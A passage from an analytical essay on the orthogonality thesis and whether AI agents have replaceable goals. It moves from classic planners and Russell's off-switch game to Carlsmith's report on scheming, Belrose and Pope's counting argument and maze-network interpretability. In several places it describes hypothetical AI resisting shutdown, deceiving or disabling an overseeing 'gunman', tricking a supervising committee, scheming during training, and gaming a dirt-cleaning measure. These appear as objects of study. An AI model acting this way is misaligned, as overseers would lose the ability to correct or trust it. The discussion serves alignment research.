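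The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already described a similar way of predicting behaviour, which he called the intentional stance. Newell thought that he and Dennett were trying to characterise the same systems. The main difference is that Dennett regarded the description as something an observer adopts, whereas Newell insisted that the knowledge level really exists. Neither view requires the agent to contain a replaceable goal.

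### The taxi in the textbook

Many students met the separation in a more concrete form in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the first edition (Russell and Norvig, 1995), compares several designs for an automated taxi. A *simple reflex agent* follows rules that link what it perceives to what it does, such as braking when the car in front brakes. Another design also keeps track of things it can't currently see, which requires knowledge of how the world changes and what its own actions do.

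A *goal-based agent* adds a description of desirable situations, such as being at the passenger's destination. It uses the same knowledge of its actions to work out which ones lead there. The designer must already provide that knowledge for a taxi that keeps track of its surroundings, so the goal is a small addition.

At a junction, the goal-based taxi consults its model of the roads, and a passenger can redirect it by naming a new destination. The reflex taxi follows rules for when to turn and when to go straight on. Those rules work for only one destination, so someone must replace them all to send it anywhere else.

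A later edition of the chapter, also titled *Intelligent Agents*, has nearly the same passage. Russell and Norvig called the goal-based agent "far more flexible" in 1995 and "more flexible" in the later edition, which adds that this is because the knowledge behind the agent's decisions is explicit and people can modify it. In both editions, a new destination requires no other change. The later edition also extends the idea to utility functions, which assign each situation a number for how desirable it is. An agent with an explicit utility function can choose its actions with one general algorithm, whatever the function is.

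The example is fair, but it is an easy case because all destinations are places on the same map, so a heuristic such as straight-line distance works for each of them. Russell and Norvig also list safety, speed, legality, comfort and profit among the things the taxi should achieve, and a new address changes none of these. The reflex taxi's braking rule also still works when the destination changes, like Herbert's layers for moving around safely. If a user gave the goal-based taxi a different kind of goal, such as losing a pursuer, they would probably have to add knowledge about how other drivers behave.

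Russell and Norvig think some agents don't need to store a goal. They judge an agent by a *performance measure*, a standard of success set by someone outside the agent. A calculator's square-root function, for example, does well by its measure without containing any description of it. They define a rational agent as one that does whatever it can expect to score best, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. This definition separates the measure from the agent's knowledge, even when the two can't be told apart in the program.

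### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

Some researchers later defined intelligence itself in this way. In a Q&A about AI written for the public, McCarthy called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, without specifying which goals.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical version in 2007. They began with an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then gave each agent π a score:

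Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simple environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K for every environment.

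The rewards come from the environment, so two environments can have the same physics and different goals. One version of the house might reward being outside with the keys, and another might reward being in bed. If the shortest program for each were 10 bits long, which is unrealistically short, each would have a weight of 1/1024. A script that always takes the keys and leaves would get the full reward in the first house and nothing in the second, adding 1/1024 to its score. An agent that can find out what the house rewards and plan for it would add nearly 2/1024 to its score.

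The measure therefore favours agents that can pursue whatever goal they are given. It does not show whether an intelligent agent could have any goal of its own. An agent that cared only about being outside, and was brilliant at it, would score low unless it found that collecting other rewards helped it get outside. Legg and Hutter measure roughly how competently an agent pursues goals that can be freely swapped, and leave aside an agent that can't be persuaded to give up its goal.

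Definitions like these make it easy to imagine the same intelligence with a different goal, because they don't measure the goal. But a definition can't show that somebody could build every such combination, or that each would be stable. Bostrom also uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and needs a separate argument for his thesis.

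### Russell's criticism

Russell later criticised the approach his textbook had taught. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he calls it the *standard model*, in which people put a fixed objective into a machine and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. He points out that other fields work the same way. Control engineers minimise a cost, statisticians minimise a loss, and economists describe people as maximising utility.

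The 1995 chapter already warned that if a cleaning agent is measured by the amount of dirt it picks up, a clever agent may bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. The later edition, whose example agent dumps the dirt back on the floor, recommends rewarding a clean floor instead. Russell came to think that better measures would not be enough, because people can't write down everything they care about. Chess is an exception, since checkmate is the whole objective. Outside such games, a machine that is good at pursuing an incomplete objective may do great damage to whatever the objective leaves out. It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it could not achieve the objective afterwards.

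This depends on the claim that people can swap goals, or at least on the idea that a capable machine will pursue whatever objective people give it, including a bad one.

Russell proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences, should start out uncertain what these are, and should learn about them from what people do. With Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, he used a simple game to show why the uncertainty matters. Suppose a household robot is thinking of locking the door while its owner is in the garden. It puts the chance that the owner wants this at 70%, in which case locking is worth 10. Otherwise the owner will be locked out, which is worth −10. The robot has three options:

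| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Lock the door at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Propose it, and let the owner switch it off | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

The robot does best by leaving the decision to the owner. If it were certain that the owner wanted the door locked, proposing to lock it and locking it at once would both be worth 10, and the robot would have no reason to keep the owner in control.

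The result assumes that the owner always decides correctly. If the owner is right 70% of the time, asking is worth 0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 3 = 4, the same as acting at once. If the owner is wrong more than 30% of the time, the robot has a reason not to ask.

In this design, the machine has beliefs about the user's goal, which the user would once have entered directly. A taxi built this way would treat a passenger's request to go to the airport as strong evidence of what the passenger wants, but not as everything the passenger wants. The passenger can still change the destination, but not the taxi's final objective of satisfying people's preferences.

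## The argument that any level of intelligence can serve any goal

A passenger cannot change the final objective of Russell's taxi, but its designers could have given it a different one. According to the orthogonality thesis, they could have chosen from an enormous range of objectives, however intelligent the taxi was. Bostrom gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

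### What the thesis claims

Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, the two axes being orthogonal, or at right angles. Each point represents an agent, and more or less every such agent is logically possible. A machine far more intelligent than any person could have as its only final goal counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi or making as many paperclips as it can. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like these than one with humanlike values.

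"More or less" allows for exceptions. A very unintelligent program may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), but says that it is false if taken literally. He excludes every goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence or is too complicated for the agent to function with, such as one that takes twenty years to check. He then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any remaining goal.

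The thesis covers only final goals. An agent's subgoals, such as unlocking the door in the house example, depend on what it knows. Bostrom argues separately that agents with very different final goals would share many subgoals, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and protecting their final goals from change. He also notes that the thesis does not imply that giving a machine a particular goal is easy in practice, even for people who know how to make it intelligent.

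### "Every" and "some"

A locksmith could open every lock with a collection of separate keys or with one master key. The master key does everything the separate keys do, but having a separate key for every lock does not mean that a master key exists.

Claims about goals can differ in the same way:

- ∀g ∃a: for every goal g, there is some intelligent agent a that pursues g.
- ∃d ∀g: there is some design d that, with any goal g put into it, gives an intelligent agent that pursues g.

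The orthogonality thesis is the weaker claim, which starts with "every goal". Bostrom's graph has a point for each combination of intelligence and goal, but that doesn't imply that anyone could move an agent from one point to another. His phrase "freely vary" is misleading, and Armstrong says explicitly that he is discussing which agents can exist, not whether their goals can change.

In Arbital's web page *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky also writes that, under the thesis, "there exists at least one possible agent" for a goal, but not every architecture has to suit every goal. His example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that maximises a signal it receives through its senses. That design would be hard to alter so that it cared about making huge diamonds in the outside world.

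The page also distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, for any goal that is feasible to pursue, there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, this agent also needs no extra complication and has no special defect, so pursuing the goal is only as hard as the goal itself. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine aliens who pay people a million dollars for each paperclip. People would have no particular trouble figuring out how to make many paperclips, so a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to figure it out too.

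The three-block world has small examples of these claims:

| Claim | Example with three blocks |
|---|---|
| For every goal, some agent pursues it | A separate reaction table for each of the 13 arrangements |
| For every goal, some agent pursues it as well as the goal allows | The same tables, if each gives the shortest sequence of moves |
| Some design accepts every goal | A planner that takes the target as an input |
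| Every design accepts every goal | False, because a finished reaction table has no goal to change |

The 13 tables satisfy the thesis as fully as the planner does within their tiny world, so the robots without a goal input are not evidence against it. Rebuilding a pattern database for each new target also fits the strong form of the thesis quite well, even though nobody can redirect a finished database.

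A planner supports the master-key claim, but only within a domain. The household planner can reach 25 goals, all involving a person, some keys and a door. It also properly tests only the goal axis of Bostrom's graph. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, illustrate the intelligence axis with chess computers, which differ greatly in strength but all have the same goal. A planner with an adjustable time limit varies both, but it covers only a small part of the graph, far from the machines Bostrom is concerned about.

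Yudkowsky's notes on the Arbital page treat the master-key claim, that people could develop advanced AI by at least one method that lets them choose its goal, as a separate proposition. This matters to anyone who hopes to build a safe machine, because it is no use knowing that a harmless agent is possible if nobody can find out how to build one.

### Intelligence as planning

A planner could fit both Bostrom's rough definition of intelligence, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and his remark that an agent can search for the best plan "in the service of any goal".

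The definition lets Bostrom set some objections aside. He discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at planning. A philosopher may also refuse to call a machine intelligent unless its goals are reasonable. Yudkowsky answers that a machine able to build a structure around a star to capture its energy is no less powerful if we don't call it intelligent.

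Defining intelligence as planning does not prove the thesis, because some planning skills might develop only in agents with certain goals. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung puts the burden of proof on critics, who must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn some problem-solving ability.

The definition could also come from fields other than planning. Philosophers since Aristotle have discussed how people choose means to their ends, and economists and decision theorists describe agents as choosing the best means to given ends.

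### Designs with a replaceable goal

The most direct argument for the thesis is an example of a design that works with any goal. Armstrong starts with an agent that has an explicit utility function. If programmers write the function as a separate part, they can replace it with any other without changing how the agent predicts and plans. Armstrong says that designs like this have orthogonality "built right into them".

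The formal agents on the Arbital page are of this kind. Their specifications leave the utility function open, and by 2017 some of these agents could reason about their own future versions and keep their goals. They are far too slow to be practical, because their computing time grows roughly as an exponential of an exponential in the size of the statements they consider. If the time were exactly 2^(2^n) steps, a statement of size 10 would take about 10^308 steps.

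Yudkowsky thinks this is still a problem for critics. Someone who believes that every advanced AI will come to value all sentient life must also believe that researchers can find efficient versions of these agents for that goal but not for making paperclips.

Search programs make this position seem less strange. Blind search treats all goals alike, but speeding it up requires adding knowledge, which is easier for some goals (a full arrangement of the tiles) than for others (a top row that adds up to 12). Likewise, an efficient agent might be easier to build for some goals than for others, and we couldn't tell which from the slow version.

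Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar doubt in the comments. The page let readers vote on how likely the thesis was, and Yudkowsky had put it at 99%. Christiano thought this was far too confident even for a weaker version of the thesis, in which the agent only had to be half as efficient as the best possible one, though he would have called that version "very likely". He also thought human values were more likely to be an exception than paperclips. He raised the possibility that powerful systems can reliably pursue only goals about their own sensory data, which would be bad for people because most of what they care about is outside the machine.

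### Designs without a utility function

Armstrong points out that neural networks, evolved programs and people have no separate utility function to replace, and he offers other arguments to cover them.

He first argues that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can probably give it any goal that some human has had, for instance by copying a particular person's brain in software. Those goals vary widely, since humans have included saints, serial killers and people who ate parts of themselves. Training could then push a copied goal further than any human has taken it.

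The next argument starts with a person who has a gun to their head. They will do almost anything, but they are no less intelligent than before. Armstrong proposes putting the threatened agent and the gunman into one program. The gunman can be very simple, because it only needs to check whether the agent is achieving some measurable goal, and to punish or erase the agent if not.

In effect, this attaches a goal test to an agent that has a different goal. A user can swap the test, but the agent's final goal is still to survive, so it has a reason to deceive or disable the gunman. Armstrong suggests that a humanlike agent would come to share the imposed goal, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors. That may happen, but not reliably enough to produce an agent with whatever goal a designer chooses. Armstrong similarly accepts that another of his proposals, a committee of human-level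 AIs that supervises a superintelligence, fails if the superintelligence can trick any such committee.

Armstrong's argument from designers is stronger. Suppose the critic is right that every superintelligence ends up with one of a few goals. A team that knew this and wanted a machine with some other goal would do everything it could to prevent it. The critic has to say that the team would always fail. Armstrong finds this very unlikely, and he is right if "always" means every team and every method. He admits that the argument is weaker against a critic who says only that some kinds of goal are out of reach.

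### Attaching an Oracle to any goal

One of Armstrong's arguments involves an *Oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose somebody connects one to an AI of ordinary human ability that has the goal G. This AI asks the Oracle what various actions would lead to, and takes the one that best achieves G. Together they make a superintelligent agent with the goal G. Since G could be almost anything, a person who denies the thesis has to deny that anybody could build an Oracle.

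The Oracle acts as the transition function of a search program, and the other AI applies the goal test. In the house, an AI whose goal is to be outside with the keys could ask the Oracle where each sequence of one, two or three actions would lead, which takes at most 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 questions. If its goal were to have the door unlocked and the keys in hand, it could ask the same questions and choose a different answer.

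The method becomes impractical for long plans. With six possible actions at each step, there are about 3.7 × 10^15 twenty-step plans. At a million answers a second, the Oracle would need over a century to go through them, so the human-level AI would have to guess which were worth asking about. The pair might therefore not be superhuman at planning, even though it would be at prediction.

The AI could instead ask, "Which action would best achieve G?" Yudkowsky argues on the Arbital page that this is an ordinary question of fact, like how many paperclips a given policy would produce. But an Oracle that can answer it for every G is a planner that accepts every goal. Armstrong seems to see the connection, because his summary says that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that nobody can build "Oracles and general purpose planners".

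So the argument reaches the thesis through a stronger claim, the master-key claim that one machine could plan for any goal. Someone who doubts that every goal could have an intelligent agent pursuing it is unlikely to accept this. But the doubter must then hold either that no machine can have such general planning ability, or that any machine that has it will refuse to use it for some goals. Armstrong finds it odd that a machine that predicts and chooses well would lose this ability when its goal changes.

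Small programs only partly support his claim. STRIPS planned for three unrelated goals with the same operators, but a search guided by a pattern database loses most of its ability when someone changes only the goal test.

### How much the thesis owes to planners

In a December 1998 mailing-list message, which Yudkowsky (1998) quotes and answers, Bostrom doubted that a superintelligence would have to be moral. His evidence was that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he did not mention any program.

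In 1999, Yudkowsky held nearly the opposite of his later view. He wanted an AI to look for the correct goals, not to receive a particular set from its programmers. He used a symbolic design to support this in *Re: FAQ Additions* (Yudkowsky, 24 February 1999). In this design, an AI with no goals considers whether anything is worth pursuing. If nothing is, all its choices are equally good, so it loses nothing by acting as if something is. General rules, such as "thinking about a goal helps to achieve it", then give it something definite to do. Yudkowsky claimed that a system reasoning this way would produce its own goals, whatever goals it started with.

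The reasoning works best as a tie-breaker for an AI that has no goal. It is much less clear why an AI that already had a goal would let a hypothetical one compete with it. But the episode is still good evidence of influence, since the argument that goals do not vary freely relied here on a formal goal system.

The next day, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Posthuman mind control*, went further and wrote that superintelligences probably wouldn't have goal systems at all. A day later, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, imagined two AIs with the same architecture. In the one he named after Bostrom, programmers had stored the goal "maximize joy" at startup, separately from the AI's knowledge and with no reasons attached, which made the goal easy to put in. In his own, the goals followed from what the AI knew. When both AIs redesigned their goal systems for efficiency, his could rebuild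 its goals from its knowledge, while the Bostrom AI might discard its goal as a relic of the old design.

Bostrom (1999), in *Re: Posthuman mind control*, replied that intelligent behaviour is smart, purposeful action, which has to be analysed in terms of an agent's goals and its plans to achieve them. If so, any system that behaves intelligently has goals by definition. This account resembles the 2012 definition of intelligence, and it does sound like a description of a planner. But Bostrom was analysing a concept, and his example of an agent was a cold, shrewd military commander.

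By 2001 Yudkowsky was designing an AI around a goal that people would choose. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) calls final goals "supergoals" and uses other terms familiar from symbolic AI, such as subgoals and a world-model. In a passage quoted in Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, he describes a goal system made up only of decisions, supergoals and beliefs. A subgoal in such a system is a belief about what leads to what.

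In his example, event A is worth 14.81 more than its absence, and event E has an 83% chance of leading to A. E is therefore worth 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29 as a subgoal. If the supergoals change so that A is worth only 10.06, the value of E automatically falls to 8.35.

Yudkowsky also has a simple example with a sponge, in which an agent's action depends equally on what it wants and what it believes:

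| The agent wants | Believes water wets and fire burns | Believes fire wets and water burns |
|---|---|---|
| A wet sponge | Puts it in water | Sets it on fire |
| A burnt sponge | Sets it on fire | Puts it in water |

The vocabulary is the clearest link to symbolic AI, but Yudkowsky warns readers not to take it as a description of a program. In a note to a diagram made of boxes, he tells them not to worry about "the classical-AI look". A box labelled "Goal B" could stand for a tangle of memories and experiences rather than a data structure. He also thought that people do not store their supergoals at a single level.

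Bostrom's 2012 paper shows even less sign of drawing on symbolic planning. It names only one AI program, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, as an example of something simple that people mistake for a mind. It cites Russell and Norvig's textbook in a footnote about the value of information. Armstrong's reference list includes Hume, Laplace and Rawls but no work on symbolic planning.

Bostrom supports the thesis with Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. If Hume was right, an agent could learn everything there is to know without acquiring a new motive. Bostrom then describes three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have desires strong enough to override any motive its beliefs gave it. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or somebody might build a system that has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires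 but still pursues whatever goal its builders want. A planner, which lists facts and goals separately, is a poor model for such a system.

On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky lists the arguments for the thesis roughly in order of when people first made them and how strong a form of it they support. The first is that there is a vast number of possible minds, most of them nothing like human ones. Hume's argument comes in the middle, and the argument from formal agents whose utility function can be chosen freely comes last.

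Planners may still have made the thesis easier to believe. Anyone who learned AI from the textbook taxi example had seen a program take a new destination without losing any skill. But no such claim appears in these texts, and their arguments would be much the same without STRIPS, since decision theory supplied the replaceable utility function and Hume had separated reason from desire more than two centuries before the General Problem Solver.

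### Two senses of intelligence

Many people who cite the thesis use it as a premise in an argument that AI could destroy humanity. Müller and Cannon, two philosophers at Eindhoven, state the argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

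The standard argument that AI threatens human survival has two premises: AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, and any level of intelligence can serve any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it. The second premise is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. People with general intelligence can also reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superintelligence that could do the same might give up a bad goal.

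Müller and Cannon's example is AlphaGo+++, an imaginary descendant of the program that beat the best human players at Go. In the standard story, it realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never realises that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary, because a program that can look far enough beyond the game to consider robbing a bank should also be able to question its goal.

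Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could certainly think about its goals, but would judge them by the goals it already has. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to care about ecosystems instead by comparing which choice leads to more paperclips, so it would usually keep its present goal.

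There are exceptions. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine changes its goal, and offers the machine a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain, for agreeing. The machine changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

He also argues that a very intelligent agent may reject a thought because it is false. The more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. To an agent that cares only about Go, "killing all humans is bad, everything else being equal" means that killing all humans would make it win fewer games, which is false.

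This reply depends on "bad" and "better" taking their meaning from the agent's own goal, and Häggström admits that they might not. If there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them compels an agent to act on them, then most of his reasoning fails. He doubts that all three hold, but he concedes that his defence is partly circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal.

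The planner is most relevant to this dispute because it illustrates that assumption. It evaluates every possible step by the goal in its goal field, and Häggström's machine likewise evaluates every possible goal by the one it already has. It isn't obvious that people work like this, since they sometimes change what they care about without being able to say which earlier goal the change served. But Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise.

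Müller and Cannon cite the fact that humans, who are general intelligences, revise their goals on reflection. The orthogonality thesis requires only that some other general intelligence would not. To refute it, Müller and Cannon would have to show that every sufficiently general intelligence must revise bad goals, and asking "what would prevent it?" does not prove that.

Dung adds that the thesis doesn't separate intelligence from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about their conclusions. Dung also thinks Häggström concedes too much. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism, the view that moral judgements motivate the people who make them. But if a machine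 said killing is wrong and then killed everyone, a strict internalist would conclude only that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

The objection weakens the argument about risk more than the thesis itself. The risk argument requires bad goals to be reasonably likely, and showing that some possible agent has a goal doesn't show how likely that goal is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticizes people who defend only the possibility and then argue as if they had shown something stronger.

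What is likely depends on how people build these machines. Dung points to *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Trainers can use more or less any reward, even a pointless one, and the program can become excellent at collecting it. Dung regards this as an analogue of the thesis, but leaves open whether the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need could also develop under any reward. The evidence so far is of separate programs for separate rewards, since a new reward usually calls for more training, which produces a different program.

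## Whether trained neural networks have a goal that can be swapped

A program trained with one reward usually needs more training to pursue another, because no line of its code specifies its goal. Most such programs are now *neural networks*, which turn an input into an output by multiplying and adding many stored numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to raise the reward. The programmer chooses the reward but writes none of the weights, and the reward is usually part of the training software, not the network that people end up using.

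The house with the locked door shows the difficulty in miniature. Suppose a network learns a value for every action in every state. The value is the reward that the action will eventually lead to, multiplied by 0.9 for each extra step before the reward arrives. The person is inside, holding the keys, and the door is locked:

| Action | Value if the reward is for being outside with the keys | Value if the reward is for being inside, keys on the hook, door locked |
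|---|---|---|
| Unlock the door | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Hang up the keys | 0.73 | 1 |

With the first reward, the network learns the values in the middle column, so it unlocks the door and the person goes out. If the person later wants to stay in for the night, hanging up the keys is the better action, but the network still has the old values and unlocks the door. Each value combines a fact about the house (how many steps away the rewarded situation is) with a choice of which situation to reward, and the network does not store the two separately. Training with the new reward would replace the values with those in the right-hand column, and the network could then no longer take the person out. With a planner, the user can switch between the two goals by editing one line.

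### The goal slot

People discussing advanced AI often still picture it as a planner. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether an AI might behave well in training only to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) writes that some analyses treat a model as having a "goal-achieving engine" that is cleanly separable from its "goal slot". The engine includes the world model and the ability to work out means to ends. If somebody changes the goal in the slot, the engine immediately starts pursuing the new one. The household planner is built this way, with its goal field as the slot.

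A toy model by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, which Carlsmith discusses in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, makes the assumption explicit. All the AIs in it have the same world model and the same procedure for finding plans, and they differ only in the goal that fills the slot. The slot can be tiny, because it only has to point to a concept already in the world model. Carlsmith estimates that if a network had 2^50 concepts, a pointer to any one of them would need at most 50 bits. At one weight per bit, that is one part in twenty billion of a network with a trillion weights.

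Carlsmith doubts that trained networks look like this. In *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, another section of his report, he calls a system clean if it divides into a goal and an engine, and messy if its purposeful behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires in which goals, beliefs and abilities are hard to tell apart. A trader who relies on good instincts for the bond market may beat one who reasons out every trade, but the same instincts would fail with cryptocurrency.

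In his best example, Bob and Fred apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work for its own sake. They are equally strong and clever, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will be gentler with the animals and horrified by what he sees. Bob has adopted the goal of doing the job well, but his compassion still affects what he notices and how he moves. So a person can understand a new goal perfectly and still be less competent at it.

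### What a replaceable goal costs

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that completely separating a goal from the means of pursuing it is inefficient. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes his argument at length. A system that can switch to any goal has to learn and keep information that is useless for its present one. The network that takes the person out of the house doesn't need information about where the lamp switch is, but a later goal might require it. A network with one goal can also store its answers to recurring situations, as the values in the table do, while a fully general system has to work them out again. Millidge concludes that full separation is neither the default nor an ideal to aim for.

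The symbolic programs bear this out, since pattern databases and compiled reaction rules were fast because somebody had chosen the goal in advance.

Belrose and Pope argue against what they call the counting argument. Roughly, it holds that many goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training and seek power afterwards, while only a few would make it behave well for harmless reasons, so training will probably produce one of the dangerous goals. Belrose and Pope think this treats a goal as a separate part of the network, which training fills from a large set of possible goals and which then determines behaviour. They call that view *goal realism* and prefer *goal reductionism*. On the reductionist view, a network learns a collection of habits that particular situations trigger, and people call the result a goal when the description fits. They estimate perhaps a 0.1% chance or less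 that future AIs will start scheming of their own accord.

They add that an explicit goal inside a program may have little control over what the program does. In their example, a hospital program collects many possible plans for an operation from a language model and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. But a hospital that never operates does avoid lawsuits over operations, so the example is less clear than they suggest.

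Millidge's argument is strongest for systems that do one job. A network that must handle thousands of goals cannot store separate shortcuts for each, and it has to learn much of the extra knowledge anyway. Carlsmith points out that developers want AIs that can do many kinds of tasks and adapt to unexpected obstacles, which favours explicit reasoning about means and ends over habits.

Human minds also count against inferring "no dangerous goals" from "no slot". Carlsmith doubts that they have a slot, yet people make long plans, seek power, and can often do an unfamiliar task decently at the first attempt. He says that messy goal-directedness is compatible with the usual worries about advanced AI.

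Nate Soares thinks those worries are grave, but he too expects language models to be messy inside. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he predicts that anyone who could see in detail how a model calculates its answers would find coincidences, hacks and "an incredible mess". He thinks that untangling the mess well enough to aim the system would also make the system more capable, so research on an AI's aims can't easily be kept apart from research on its abilities. When he predicts that powerful AIs will "care about" outcomes, he means only that they will behave that way, whatever is going on inside. Belrose and Pope disagree with him mainly about how a capable but messy system would behave.

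The cost argument casts doubt on the hope that people could correct a finished system by replacing only its goal. It doesn't affect the orthogonality thesis, because a separate network for each goal would satisfy that thesis, and none of the networks would need a goal slot.

### What an agent with many goals has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that bears on how much of the drawback Millidge describes a general agent can avoid. The paper considers agents that take a goal as an input and choose actions to achieve it. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ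 is the agent's failure rate.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can watch such an agent respond to goals can work out, from its choices alone, how its actions change the world. Suppose a household robot is used to a faulty latch, and a push opens the door 70% of the time. Somebody gives the robot this goal: either ring a bell and then push the door 100 times with at most k openings, or sound a buzzer and then push it 100 times with more than k openings. A robot that does well must start with whichever is likelier to succeed. If k is 70 or more, it rings the bell, and if k is 69 or less, it sounds the buzzer. By trying different values of k, the questioner finds the switching point and learns that the door opens about 70% of the time. (This is a simplified version of their method.)

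If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The formula gives these limits:

| True probability | Depth of goals | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

An agent that succeeds only half as often as it could must still contain accurate information if its goals are long enough. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability, so the agent may have no information about rare events.

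The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent observes the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to partial observation and randomness. It also requires less of the agent, which needs to handle only long goals built from two different subgoals.

Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. Their procedure still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

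The theorem does not cover an agent whose goals all concern the next state. Richens and colleagues show that even if such an agent always acts as well as possible, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. The theorem also does not cover a robot with one job, such as Rodney Brooks's can collector, although Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model is one of the ideas Richens and colleagues set out to test.

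The theorem by Richens and colleagues implies that a system competent at many long goals must have the knowledge that Millidge describes as costly. But the theorem starts from an agent that already accepts goals as inputs, so it can't show that a network trained for one reward has a replaceable goal. Richens and colleagues also say they prove only that the information is present in the agent's choices. The agent might not use it to plan.

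### Editing a maze-solving network

Researchers can look for a goal more directly by examining a network's internals. Several groups have studied a network from experiments by Langosco and colleagues, who trained networks on video games and then changed the games. In one game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the network learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. In another game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

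Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied this second network, which has 3.5 million weights, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They first ran it on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between cheese and corner. Predictions based on three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point of decision, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network thus seems to have at least two goals, and the layout of the maze influences which one it follows.

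Mini and colleagues then looked at the network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each input. About halfway through, the network produces 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers. In 11 of these grids, the high numbers were where the cheese was. To test whether these grids affected the network's moves, they replaced them with the same grids from another maze. The network's most likely move at the point of decision changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

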